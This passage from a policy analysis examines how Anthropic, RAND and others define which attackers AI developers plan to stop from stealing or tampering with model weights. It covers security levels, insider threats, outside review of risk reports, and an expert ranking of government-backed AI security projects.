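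| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in key fields | Research unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers, and log all critical development work to look for threats, including insiders | Stop groups backed by leading states, probably with security close to SL4, and prevent misuse by any insider, including the chief executive |

The recommendations cover tampering as well as theft, since an attacker could cause harm by modifying a model. They also include the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025. The company's own plan includes looking for suspicious behaviour by insiders, but the company does not promise to stop those with the most access.

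Even the recommendations may be too weak for the attackers they describe. RAND defines SL4 as enough to stop most standard operations by leading states, but not their top-priority ones. A model that could automate the work of a leading research team would be an obvious top priority for a rival state, so RAND's scale would call for SL5. Anthropic adds that developers should adjust their security to the strongest plausible attackers. However, Anthropic would exclude attackers who belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime, so an international agreement could remove a state's companies from the attackers developers plan for without changing those companies' ability to steal.

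Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argues that if it paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company made some commitments depend on what its competitors do. For example, if it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk.

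Feasibility also played a part. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped to work with governments on "safeguards that are difficult for one company to achieve alone" by the time its models became more capable.

### Danger, feasibility and honest limits

If the range of attackers that developers plan for depended only on danger, it would widen as models became more capable. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry widen from small teams to leading states, but its own plan widens much less. For AI that could replace scarce weapons experts, Anthropic recommends that developers aim for roughly SL4, but it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. This difference is good evidence that danger determines which attackers Anthropic thinks developers should stop, while competition and feasibility limit which ones it promises to stop.

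Critics can argue that a company free to choose its own attackers will leave out the ones it can't stop, then report that it has met its standard. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They also warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. RAND makes the related point that when a theft could harm the public, one security team's unusual view of the threats can have consequences far beyond its company.

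Developers should be honest about the limits of their threat models. A company that promised in 2024 to stop OC5 attackers would have been promising something RAND considered impossible. Naming the excluded attackers also lets outsiders dispute the reasons for excluding them, whereas a general promise of strong security gives them little to examine.

This defence works only if the company explains why it left each attacker out. Leaving out an attacker who could do little extra harm with the weights exposes the public to little extra risk. But if the company can't stop an attacker who could do great harm, the danger remains, and the company should weigh it when deciding whether to build or release the model. Anthropic gave the first reason in 2025 and moved towards the second in 2026. It now also commits to publishing regular risk reports that acknowledge when a model poses significant risks,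 even if competitors' models are just as risky.

### Who contributes and who checks

Security staff play a large part in Anthropic's planning. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It suggested using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to identify ways someone might steal model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to hire a range of outside specialists to simulate attacks, including theft by an insider and a compromised software supplier.

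Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft the risk reports, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. A full outside review is required only in some cases, including when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. It is also required when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

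Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and to have experience testing AI for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Its listed requirements do not include experience with espionage, insider threats or network security, although it may divide a report among reviewers by subject. A reviewer who is excellent at testing models could miss that a report understates the risk of bribery.

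Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk identification, which includes working out how a danger could lead to harm, was 16%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the researchers found independent oversight largely absent.

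These scores reflect written commitments, so a company's security could be better or worse than its document suggests. They cover risk management as a whole and do not show which thieves OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the others plan to stop. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

Governments have information and powers that companies lack, including secret intelligence about other states' attacks. RAND expected that reaching SL5, the highest of the security levels introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a US national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements.

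### How experts ranked security projects

Experts also gave government a leading role in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda from RAND and the AI security testing company Irregular. Fourteen experts met to rate the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5, and they could skip projects. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a single 5 counted as much as ten 4s.

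The table shows the four highest scores. The number of raters and the plain averages follow from the published scores and standard deviations.

| Project | Raters | Published score | Plain average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US government strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI | 9 | 46.89 | 4.00 |
| Government intelligence for AI companies about threats to them | 12 | 46.75 | 4.33 |
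| Rules for what AI agents may do outside their own systems | 12 | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing, which protects weights and code while they are in use | 11 | 42.73 | 4.36 |

The deterrence strategy came first because four of its nine raters gave it a 5, although the other five gave it ratings from 2 to 4. Ranked by average rating, it would come last of these four projects and confidential computing would come first. The order within the table means little, because less than one point separates the top three, and the deterrence strategy's score would have risen by ten points if one rater had given it a 5 instead of a 4. All 11 raters gave confidential computing a 4 or 5, and RAND's experts strongly backed it in 2024, so its support is more convincing.

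The agenda also includes government-supported background checks for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. The researchers ranked these checks 11th for cost-effectiveness, which they calculated by dividing importance by the effort required, then by the number of existing efforts plus one.

Commercial interests could have influenced the agenda. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells security testing and auditing, and that several of their recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The agenda is also not fully independent of RAND's scale, because Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular worked on both.

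The results can't show whether cybersecurity experts and AI experts have different priorities, because the researchers put both in one category and did not publish scores by background. That category had eight participants. Three others specialised in AI policy and national security, and three had expertise in both areas.

They nevertheless recommend that cybersecurity and machine-learning experts work together to model the threat of an attacker who turns a company's own AI agents against it. They argue that without one of the two groups, a threat model may be too abstract to use or too narrow to anticipate new attacks. Researchers have found gaps in knowledge among both security analysts and developers, which is consistent with this argument, but the workshop did not test the argument itself.
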